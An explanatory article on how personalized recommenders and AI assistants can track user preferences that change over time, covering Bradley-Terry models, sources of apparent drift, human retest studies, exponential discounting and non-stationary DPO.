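# Tracking preferences that change over time in personalized models

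## What a personalized model sees when a user changes

A personalized model is a machine-learning system that fits its output to one person. The older kind is the recommender system, which chooses the films, songs or posts a person sees next. AI assistants built on large language models are newer, and many of them keep notes on their users and adjust the length, tone or content of their answers accordingly. Both kinds store or compute a representation of the person's preferences, called a user model. They build it from feedback, which is any evidence of preference the system receives, such as a rating, a click, a choice between two responses or a plain statement. Preference drift is any change over time in the preferences that generate this feedback, and it is rarely explicit in the feedback itself. A system that misses drift keeps acting on preferences the user no longer has, while one that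 detects drift by mistake stops acting on preferences that haven't changed.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes several forms of user model, including embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for users with similar tastes), personalized reward models, which score responses as the user would, and preference statements that the system places in the language model's input. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) sorts the methods by whether the information sits in the input, as retrieved history or a written profile, or in the parameters, as a small set of weights for that user alone. A user can read and correct a note such as "prefers detailed answers", but not an embedding.

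### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to learn preferences from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, and the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(user prefers a to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

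Here x is the prompt, a and b are two responses, and r is the reward model, which assigns the scores. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1.4 gives about 80 percent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 percent.

A personalized version gives each user her own r. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits one Bradley-Terry model per user by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the choice the user made. The developer can then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or have it write several and keep the one that scores highest. The scores have no absolute meaning because, as *PerSPL* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that a user ranks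 detailed answers above short ones, and how reliably, but not whether she is happy with either.

### The assumption that preferences stand still

The formula has no term for time. The usual method assumes that preferences are stationary, meaning they do not change over time, so it treats a choice from last year and a choice from this morning as two readings of the same r. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that when preferences do change, the changes "appear as label noise", as if the user had made mistakes in recording what she wanted.

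Suppose a user has compared a detailed answer with a short one 100 times and chosen the detailed one 80 times. The lead for the detailed answer that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.4. The fit is the same if the 80 detailed choices all came first and the last 20 were all short, because the training penalty is a sum over comparisons, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A user who has switched completely to short answers therefore gets the same user model as one who steadily prefers detail but picks the short answer one time in five.

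If the new choices come to balance the old ones, the old preference's lead shrinks to zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes this failure between people. One user prefers formal answers, another prefers casual ones, and a shared reward model scores the two styles about equally and suits neither user. Pooling one person's past and present choices has the same effect within a single user model. Son and colleagues' remedy first gives the reward a time index, r(x, a, t), and then must set how much weight old choices get.

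The assumption that preferences are stationary is common, and researchers who rely on it often acknowledge doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a personalized reward model, lists static preferences as a limitation and adds that existing benchmarks mostly offer static snapshots of users. The assumption may do little harm within a single session, but it is much harder to defend over months of use. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that a person's higher-level goals can shift considerably in that time.

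### A user who starts asking for short answers

Suppose a user has always wanted detailed answers from her AI assistant. Given two responses, she picks the longer one, and the assistant has noted that she "prefers detailed answers". Then she starts asking for short answers, and the assistant has to decide whether to change the note.

A wrong note about a user's preferences can harm the user. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five language models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety, changing only what the assistant remembered about the user. Adding a line that said the user prefers short, simple answers made every model more likely to omit information that would change the decision or protect the user. The share of answers with such a gap rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Depending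 on the model, between 78 and 96 percent of the answers with a gap gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still include this information. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini once kept the safety warning in a 23-word answer. But the risk of omission arises in questions the user did not have in mind when she asked for brevity, and if she no longer wants short answers, the note exposes her to that risk without any benefit.

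Her new requests have four possible explanations. One is a lasting change in her preference, which holds across occasions and contexts. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models keep up with changing users, describes a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct frameworks, but never says so. Such shifts happen in real people, but not with most life events. In the survey behind the benchmark, 17.5 percent of events came with a large change in several related preferences.

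She may instead be in a mood or situation, or have a short-lived need, that changes what she wants for a while. She may have a deadline, for example, or be reading on her phone. The situation may also recur every day. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a preference as a state that depends on the user, the context, the attribute and the time. In its benchmark, 18 of 56 pairs of user and attribute have different settings at work and in private life, but the four users are drawn from television characters, so the proportion is weak evidence about real people. If our user likes short answers only at work, and a growing share of her questions come from work, her feedback will shift towards short answers even though neither her work preference nor her private one has changed.

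Assistants tend to record a passing state as a permanent trait. In another of Cahyono's tests, a user mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in their own notes in 78 to 100 percent of runs, and could turn that one remark into a general description of the person.

An apparent change in preference may also be noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way, even when nothing about them has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged pairs of responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. With ten people these numbers are rough, and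 a different mood on the second day may account for some of the reversals. Responses also differ in several ways at once, so it can be unclear why a user chose one. Longer answers tended to win in this study, but so did answers with more headings, and a user who picks the shorter response may have found it better written.

The last explanation is induced drift, the part of preference drift that the system's own outputs cause. Suppose the provider shortened the assistant's replies to reduce computing costs. After some months, the user expects short replies and finds long ones tiresome. Her requests for short replies are sincere, but she makes them because she got used to the replies the assistant gave her.

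Experiments show that an assistant can change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1 percent said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a human. They were asked right after the conversation, so part of the gap may have faded by the next day. But in a 28-day study with OpenAI, the share of participants who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent. The rise came from people who had personal or open-ended conversations. Those assigned impersonal topics hardly changed their preference, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

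Even an assistant that isn't personalized can have such effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, several changes in how participants dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization. Neither study measured a preference for short answers, so induced drift is a plausible explanation for the running example but has not been tested directly.

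### A hidden preference and its noisy readings

Let u_t be the user's preference at time t, as distinct from what the system observes. In HorizonBench, u_t is a list of settings, and the reward for a response depends on it. The language model receives only the conversation history, never u_t. In the running example, u_t is a single number that measures how much more the user values a detailed answer than a short one. Each choice is a noisy measurement of u_t, because she picks the detailed answer with probability σ(u_t), which is about 80 percent at u_t = 1.4 and about 20 percent at u_t = −1.4.

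Personality psychology makes a similar division. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes behavior as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. A lasting change shifts the stable level, a passing state shifts the response to the situation, and noise shifts neither. Measuring these parts separately is hard. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people on 26 psychological dimensions and found that 72 to 74 percent of the variance was between posts by the same person. Because this figure includes measurement error as well as the effect of the situation, it is an upper limit on the share that situations explain. It also concerns traits that software inferred from text, which differ from preferences such as a taste for long answers.

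Suppose the user now chooses the short answer five times in a row. The probability of this is about 1 in 3,000 if u_t is still 1.4, but about 1 in 3 if u_t has dropped to −1.4, so repetition is strong evidence against noise. It can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing state or from induced drift, because each of these can put u_t at −1.4 for those five choices and so make them equally probable. The three explanations differ in what u_t will be next month, or in what it would have been if the assistant had replied differently, and the five choices don't record either of these.

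| Explanation | What happens to u_t | Which answers suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | It falls and stays low | Short ones from now on |
| Passing state | It falls, then returns when the situation ends | Short ones now, detailed ones later |
| Noise | It does not move | Detailed ones, as before |
| Induced drift | It falls because earlier replies were short | Open to dispute: short ones suit her as she is, detailed ones suit the preference she would otherwise have had |

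The same conversation history can fit several different sequences of preferences, so real conversations do not reveal which one was right. Li and colleagues therefore built the HorizonBench test from simulated users. They chose the sequence of preferences first, then generated the conversations from it.

The explanations can also overlap. Suppose the user asks for short answers because of a deadline, and the assistant saves a note. The note keeps the replies short after the deadline has passed. By the summer she has grown used to them, and her feedback has looked the same throughout.

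### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Machine learning researchers have long studied such changes as concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) illustrates the main types with a newspaper reader called Kate. In sudden drift, a new interest appears overnight, as when Kate has to write an article about New Zealand meat prices. In gradual drift, old and new reading habits coexist for a time, with the new one turning up more and more often, as when Kate reads more about real estate while thinking more seriously about buying a flat. In recurring drift, an earlier interest returns at times that are hard to predict, as when she looks up racing drivers some days after a race.

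Random noise does not count as drift in this scheme because the source of the data has not changed, but Žliobaitė warns that the first signs of gradual drift are easy to mistake for noise. The usual criterion, given by Khan and Sadaoui (2026) in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, is that a new pattern must remain stable for some time to count as drift, with the designer choosing how long.

The speed of a drift does not show its cause. Kate's interest in meat prices began suddenly and is a passing state, since it will presumably end with the article, but a new job can change a person's tastes just as suddenly and permanently. Induced drift may well be gradual because it builds up over many replies, but changes that come with age may be gradual too.

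Khan and Sadaoui also separate real drift, in which the same input now calls for a different answer, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs has changed. If our user starts asking the assistant for train times and unit conversions, she will accept short answers to those questions but may still want a full page on her mortgage. A user model that records only the length of the answers she picks will falsely register a change in her preferences.

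### Reacting fast or slowly

A system that reacts quickly follows noise, while one that reacts slowly serves superseded preferences, which the user once expressed but no longer holds. Some lag is unavoidable even in a simulation with a known target, because feedback arrives only after each interaction. In *PREFER* (2026), which tracks what readers want from summaries of reviews, the estimates trailed a shifting preference for this reason.

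In the running example, suppose a system flags a change as soon as the user picks the short answer three times in a row. If her preference jumps from 1.4 to −1.4, the system detects the change after about five choices on average. If her preference hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm within a hundred comparisons is still close to 50 percent. Requiring five short answers in a row cuts that chance to about 2 percent but raises the average wait for a real reversal to about ten choices. Milder changes take much longer to detect. If the user has only become indifferent, she will take 62 choices on average to produce a run of five.

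The stationary method is among the slowest to adapt because it weighs all feedback equally. If 80 of the user's 100 old comparisons favored detail, she would need to make about 100 new ones at her new rate before the fitted lead for detail fell to zero. Until then, the system would keep ranking the detailed answer first.

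## How much people's preferences move over weeks

How quickly a user model should react depends on how often people's preferences change, and on how often their answers change when their preferences haven't. Li and colleagues surveyed real people to measure how often preferences change, so that the preferences of simulated users in HorizonBench would change about as often. Researchers measure the inconsistency in people's answers by asking them the same question again.

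### Before and after a planned event

The survey followed 160 people through seven rounds over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In every round, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as a liking for spicy food, and others concerned values, such as seeking recognition. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next round, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again.

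By then, 470 of the planned events had happened or were under way and had a full set of ratings. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. About 82 events, or 17.5 percent, met this criterion (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9 percent). The ratings that moved this far changed by 3.64 points on average, more than the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. But only 2.61 of the six ratings per event moved that far on average, so an assistant that discarded everything it knew about a user after a big event would lose much that was still accurate.

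The participants were not typical users. All but one were between 18 and 39, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training, where rating things is part of the job. None of the survey's 13 preference categories covers how an assistant should write, and a preference for short answers may well be either more or less stable than a preference for spicy food.

### The missing comparison

A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues don't report how often ratings move this far when no event takes place. Large moves followed 17.5 percent of events, but without that rate we can't tell whether the events caused nearly all of those moves or very few. Participants also picked the six preferences because they expected the event to change them, which may have made them more likely to report an effect. And someone looking forward to a hiking trip may rate the outdoors unusually highly beforehand,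 then return to their normal rating.

The released data could largely show whether the events explain the large changes in preferences. Some participants reported that their event had been delayed or cancelled, and the main estimate excludes those events. If large changes were just as common after cancelled events as after events that took place, the events would explain little. The 52 standing preferences offer a second comparison, since everyone rated them in every round regardless of what had happened.

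A rough calculation shows how much noise it would take to produce the result. Suppose no preference changed, and each rating contained a random error. To get 17.5 percent of events, about one rating in eight would have to move three points or more by chance. A random error with a standard deviation of a little over one point would do that, which is not much for a quick answer on a questionnaire. But the same error would give the wrong figures at other cutoffs:

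| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | The same, if equal random error were the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | about 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | about 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 17.5% (chosen to match) |
| 4 points | 6.6% | about 2% |

The last column assumes that everyone's errors are equally large and that the six errors are unrelated. Compared with that column, the actual ratings were steadier after most events and jumped further after a few. This pattern could come from real changes after some events, or from a handful of careless participants whose ratings jump around all the time. The cancelled events would help distinguish these explanations.

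The estimate also stops at the first follow-up, about two weeks after the initial rating, so it doesn't separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Participants kept rating the preferences tied to earlier events in later rounds, so these changes could be tracked for longer. They also forecast their own future ratings. Economists have found that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones, an error called projection bias, and Li and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to test for it. If these participants show the same bias, asking a user whether her new preference will last is less reliable than it seems.

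### Asking the same question twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask a person the same question again before their preference has had time to change much. The variation between their answers is the noise floor, which is how much answers differ even when the preference has not changed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68.0 percent agreement after three days, which can be interpreted with the Bradley-Terry model. If a person picks her favored response with probability p each time, two choices agree when she picks the favored response both times or the other response both times, so the chance of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, which matches the user in the running example.

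Her level of noise therefore seems realistic, though the evidence is only 75 comparisons from ten people. Allowing only for sampling error, the true agreement rate could be from about 57 to 79 percent, which puts p between 0.69 and 0.88. Some of the disagreements may also not be reversals, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

The noise floor also limits how well any model can predict a user's choices. At p = 0.8, even a model with a perfect estimate of the user's preference would be wrong one time in five. For pairs in which participants had first called one response much better, the same calculation gives p of about 0.85. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8 percent of such choices, so its room for improvement is smaller than the remaining 27.2 points. The paper used only these clear preferences because the slight ones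 were so unreliable. That is sensible when preferences are stable, but a system that tracks change would lose useful evidence, since a preference is likely to become slight before it reverses.

An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), repeated its questions many more times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that came back every time with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the study's two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time on the three controversial repeated pairs, and 1 percent of the time or less on the three where nearly everyone agreed.

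A person's noise floor therefore depends on how close the choice is, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues confirmed this by estimating how much weight each participant gave each feature and using those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

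A system that fits a new user model every week and treats any difference from the last one as drift would find drift even in people whose preferences are stable. In the same experiment, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. With one standard method, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible pairs of patients, not much more than the 73.4 percent for models of different people. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6 percent of pairs, because one session provides too few answers to determine the rule precisely. More than half of the disagreement between two models of the same person would therefore arise even if that person were perfectly consistent.

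### Answers without a preference behind them

Repeated answers can also differ because the person had no settled preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 683 pairs in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20 percent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical.

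The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Such a reply can look balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The researchers attributed four of the remaining five to measurement problems such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

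These shares describe cases that the researchers had selected for large disagreements, so they don't mean that 57 percent of all feedback is empty. The sorting also depends on content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude largely because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, which helps explain why Ghafouri and colleagues found only non-attitudes among the inconsistencies on generic content.

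The distinction is still useful for tracking. If the user doesn't care how the assistant says hello, there is no preference to track, and any trend in her scores is due to chance. A constructed preference depends on what she is thinking about at the time, so it behaves much like a passing state. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one option in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning, but they object to treating every inconsistency as the same kind of random error.

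Some of the variation may be systematic. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors might not cancel out in a larger sample. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

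### Splitting behavior into trait, state and error

Latent state-trait theory is psychology's standard version of the split between a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. The usual names for the three are trait (T), state (S) and error (E), and for person p in context c they add up to the measured score:

score(p, c) = T(p) + S(p, c) + E(p, c)

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variance that comes from stable differences between people:

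ICC = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(S) + Var(E))

If the ICC for liking long answers were 1, each user's liking for them would stay constant, and a fixed user model would be enough. If it were 0, knowing who the user is would not help predict how long an answer she wants. The remaining share of the variance, 1 − ICC, is within persons and combines the effect of the situation (S) with error (E). To separate the two, a researcher must measure the same person more than once in the same situation, because the situation's effect repeats and the error doesn't. Because T has no time index, a lasting change between two measurements also counts as within-person variance.

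Harry and colleagues applied this scheme to their Reddit dataset, Chameleon, which has three posts by each user, each from a different forum. They extracted features from every post with two programs. One matched the words against dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other used the language model GPT-4o to find and interpret revealing passages. GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of the post, once from each set of features. This gave two scores per post on each of 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC for the combined scores was 0.27, which leaves about 73 percent of the variance within persons. Harry and colleagues attribute this share to context and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do.

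### How much of the 73 percent is state

The design can't support that conclusion because it has only one post per person in each forum. Comparing the two scoring methods helps show how large the error is. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores on a scale is roughly the share of the variance that reflects something both methods measure, whether trait or state. That correlation averaged 0.06. Taken at face value, trait and state together would account for about 6 percent of the variance, and most of the rest would be error or specific to one method.

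Harry and colleagues reply that the methods are calibrated differently but agree on the shape of each profile, since the 26 scores the two methods gave to the same post had an average correlation of 0.71. But a difference in calibration can't explain the correlation of 0.06, because a correlation stays the same when one method's scores are all higher or more spread out. The 0.71 may also be weak evidence that the methods agree about individuals, because the scales have different ranges and typical levels. Most people score higher on benevolence than on gambling, for example, and in four of the study's six example profiles, benevolence is between 4.5 and 5.9 and gambling between 1.4 and 2.4. Two methods that captured only this general pattern would agree well on every post. Comparing profiles from different people's posts would show how much of the 0.71 comes from the pattern.

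Pure noise would produce very similar ICCs across scales and methods, although Harry and colleagues also argue that it would have made them vary more. Suppose every score were random with a variance of 1. The averages of users' three posts would then have a variance of 1/3. An estimate that treats this variance as stable differences between users gives an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25. The reported values range from 0.25 to 0.31. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per user inflates the differences between people, and they therefore call their 73 percent conservative. It would be conservative as an estimate of state and error combined, but not of state alone.

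Harry returned to the data in a later paper with Feng. They note that the earlier figure was calculated without removing measurement noise. Using an ICC that corrects for the small number of posts, they find that only about 1 percent of the variance in the Big Five personality traits is between people. The two results are consistent, since a true ICC of 0.013 would appear as about 0.26 in the uncorrected calculation.

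Harry and Feng treat the 1 percent as the real pattern of human behavior and test simulated people against it. More likely, the scores barely capture personality. Harry and colleagues cite work by the psychologist William Fleeson, who typically found much higher ICCs, from 0.20 to 0.40, for Big Five behavior. The correction removes the error from averaging only three posts, but not the error in scoring each post. That noise remains, as Harry and Feng recognize, so the other 99 percent is still a mixture of state and error.

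People's situations affect what they post. Both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in a forum for suicidal people, and higher security and achievement scores to posts about personal finance, as Harry and colleagues had predicted. This is their best evidence that the variation within persons isn't pure noise, but it doesn't show that situations have a large effect. If the typical mood of each forum explained much of this variation, subtracting each forum's average score should have reduced the within-person share. Instead, the share rose slightly, from 72.7 to 73.4 percent. People may still respond differently to the same forum, which this test would miss. Chameleon therefore gives no usable estimate of how much of the change in a user's feedback comes from her situation.

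### How many contrary choices it takes

The survey and the repeat-judgment studies allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a system needs before treating a preference as changed. In the survey, a given preference linked to an event moved by three points or more after about 8 percent of events, excluding events where only one rating or all six moved. Suppose a user has just been through such an event, and treat 8 percent as the chance that her preference has reversed, so that she now picks the short answer 80 percent of the time instead of 20. Each short choice is four times as likely if her preference has changed as if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a change by four. The probability of a change rises from 8 to 26 percent after one short choice, 58 percent after two and 85 percent after three.

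If most of the large moves in the survey were noise, the starting probability might be closer to 1 percent. Three short choices would then raise it to only 39 percent, and it would take five to pass 90 percent. Uncertainty about the noise floor matters about as much. If p is 0.69, the low end of the range consistent with the ten participants' answers, each choice multiplies the odds by only 2.2, and three short choices raise the probability from 8 to 49 percent.

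## Discounting and forgetting old feedback

Counting contrary choices is practical when the system can identify a moment, such as the start of a new job, when a preference may have changed. Usually it can't, and the simplest response is to always give old feedback less influence than new feedback.

A sliding window keeps the last w pieces of feedback and drops the rest. Exponential weighting keeps all the feedback but multiplies each piece's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of age. With γ = 0.9, the newest piece has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and one from 20 steps ago about 0.12.

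### What the discount factor controls

Take a quantity that the system observes repeatedly with some noise, such as a user's rating of long answers. After observation y_t, the exponentially weighted estimate is

estimate_t = (y_t + γ·y_(t−1) + γ²·y_(t−2) + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Once the history is long, a simple update gives the same result without any stored observations:

estimate_t = γ·estimate_(t−1) + (1 − γ)·y_t

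The half-life is the age at which an observation has lost half its weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations whose average would be just as noisy:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the estimate averages about 19 observations and the half-life is 6.6 steps. With γ = 0.99, it averages about 199 and the half-life is 69 steps. The larger sample reduces noise but slows the response to change. Suppose the true value jumps by one unit and stays there. Each update multiplies the remaining error by γ, so after k observations the estimate is still off by γ^k on average. After ten observations, the average error is 0.35 with γ = 0.9 and 0.90 with γ = 0.99.

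| γ | Half-life (steps) | Effective sample size | Error left 10 observations after a jump of 1 | Typical noise in estimating an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.03 | 17 points |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 19 | 0.35 | 9 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 0.60 | 6 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 0.90 | 3 points |

An estimate from a sliding window of 19 observations is as noisy as an exponentially weighted estimate with γ = 0.9, and if the true value drifts at a constant rate, both trail it by nine steps' worth of drift. Their errors differ after a sudden jump. Ten observations later, the window estimate is off by an average of 47% of the jump and the weighted estimate by 35%. After 19 observations, the window contains only new data and its average error is zero, while the weighted estimate is still off by 14% of the jump.

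When feedback consists of comparisons instead of ratings, the system multiplies each comparison's training penalty by its weight before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. For the user who reverses her preference after 100 comparisons, the model's estimated preference for detail reaches zero after about 100 new choices with equal weights, about 49 with γ = 0.99, and about 7 with γ = 0.9.

Fast discounting does little harm when a preference is as strong as hers, because noise of 9 points rarely pushes an 80 percent share below half. It does more harm when the preference is weak. If a user picks the detailed answer only 60 percent of the time, a system with γ = 0.9 will rank the short answer first about a fifth of the time, even though the user's preference hasn't changed. With γ = 0.99, this happens less than 1 percent of the time.

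### Choosing the discount factor

If the rate of drift were known, the best compromise would follow from a short calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one observation and d the drift per step. The squared error from noise is σ²/n_eff, and the squared error from lag is about d²·n_eff²/4. Their sum is smallest when

n_eff ≈ (2σ²/d²)^(1/3)

For a user whose share of detailed choices falls from 80 to 20 percent over 100 choices, this gives an effective sample size of about 21, or γ of about 0.91. If the fall takes 1,000 choices, the effective sample size rises to about 96 and γ to 0.98. So when preferences drift ten times more slowly, the model should average less than five times as much feedback.

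In practice nobody knows d, but the feedback can help to choose γ. The system runs several copies of the user model, each with its own discount factor. Before learning from a new choice, each copy assigns it a probability, and the system adds the negative logarithm of that probability to the copy's running penalty. The system can then use the γ of the copy with the lowest penalty, which has predicted this user best. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. It needs no separate test data, because each copy is tested on every choice before learning from it, and each prediction uses only earlier choices.

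The comparison takes a lot of feedback, however. For a user with a stable 80 percent preference, γ = 0.99 should score better than γ = 0.9, but by so little per choice that the difference would take roughly 300 choices to distinguish clearly from chance. A complete reversal has a much larger effect, because while the γ = 0.99 copy catches up, it accumulates about as much extra penalty as the γ = 0.9 copy accumulates from noise over 1,500 choices without any change. If users reverse more often than once every 1,500 choices, γ = 0.9 will score better overall, even though it's the worse choice in most weeks. A developer with few comparisons per user would have to choose γ from many users' pooled data, and would miss differences in how quickly they change.

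A good score is also not enough to identify what kind of change the discount factor reflects. A small γ will better predict the choices of someone with frequent deadlines, because the model switches to short answers soon after each deadline appears and back soon after it passes. But that γ would be the wrong measure of how long her preferences last.

### Training a language model on dated comparisons

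Son and colleagues apply exponential weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO makes the model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model from before this training. Their variant, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, minimizes

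L = − Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ( τ·log[π(a_i | x_i) / π_ref(a_i | x_i)] − τ·log[π(a′_i | x_i) / π_ref(a′_i | x_i)] )

Here a_i is the preferred response to prompt x_i, a′_i is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference copy. The constant τ sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π_ref. T is the present time step and t_i is the time step of comparison i, so comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have full weight. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

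The method has a mathematical guarantee for a simplified model whose scores are linear in d fixed features. The guarantee assumes that the total drift, the sum of the distances that the best parameters move from each step to the next, stays below a known bound B. The changes can otherwise follow any pattern, including one large jump. With γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best achievable at time T by at most about d·B^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this maximum shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need only four times as many when preferences are stationary.

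The bound on drift and the need for data at every step restrict how far the guarantee applies to a person. If her preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to T, and the limit on the shortfall gets larger as data accumulate. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of comparisons from her in every time step, a requirement she would not meet if she stopped using the assistant for a month.

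Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 20 comparisons in each of 100 steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80 percent of new preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, a range that includes the value of about 0.94 given by the formula from the guarantee. A sliding window did as well when it covered the last 33 steps, all of them stable, but did worse when it also included part of the period of change.

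This wide range of workable values depends on having 20 comparisons per step. At γ = 0.5, the effective sample size is three steps, or 60 comparisons. If a user supplied one comparison per step, the effective sample size would be three comparisons.

NS-DPO was tested on sudden drift by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 pairs of responses spread over 100 time steps. One reward model chose the preferred responses before a change point, and another chose them afterwards. With γ = 0.95 and a change at step 81, the new judgments carry about 65 percent of the weight, compared with 20 percent in ordinary DPO. NS-DPO's advantage was greatest, at up to 20 percentage points, when the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. With no drift, it matched ordinary DPO, so the effective sample of about 3,900 comparisons left after discounting was evidently still enough.

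The test of gradual drift used survey data on global issues, with preferences moving step by step from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO stayed above 60 percent accuracy, while the stationary methods reached about 55 percent. Writing the time step into the prompt, so the model could learn how preferences depended on the date, didn't help meaningfully.

A further experiment with sudden drift is less informative about real use. The preferences switched from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety at step t_cp, and Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − ln(100)/(100 − t_cp). This gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, feedback from the time of the change has less than 1 percent of full weight. NS-DPO beat the stationary methods, but choosing its discount factor required knowing the change point. The experiment with two reward models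 is fairer evidence because γ stayed at 0.95 wherever the change occurred.

All these comparisons came from a dataset with known dates, and training produced one fixed model for everybody. Tracking a single user this way would require separate weights for her and regular retraining on her few comparisons. The experiments show that discounting can remove outdated labels from a large dataset, but not how well it works on the small amount of feedback one person gives.

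### When the system chooses what the user sees

A personalized system affects which feedback it gets, unlike a fixed dataset, which already contains comparisons covering both old and new favorites. If an assistant gives only detailed answers because the user used to like them, the user can't choose a short one. Discounting old feedback can't fix this alone, because the assistant never gets the new feedback that should outweigh it.

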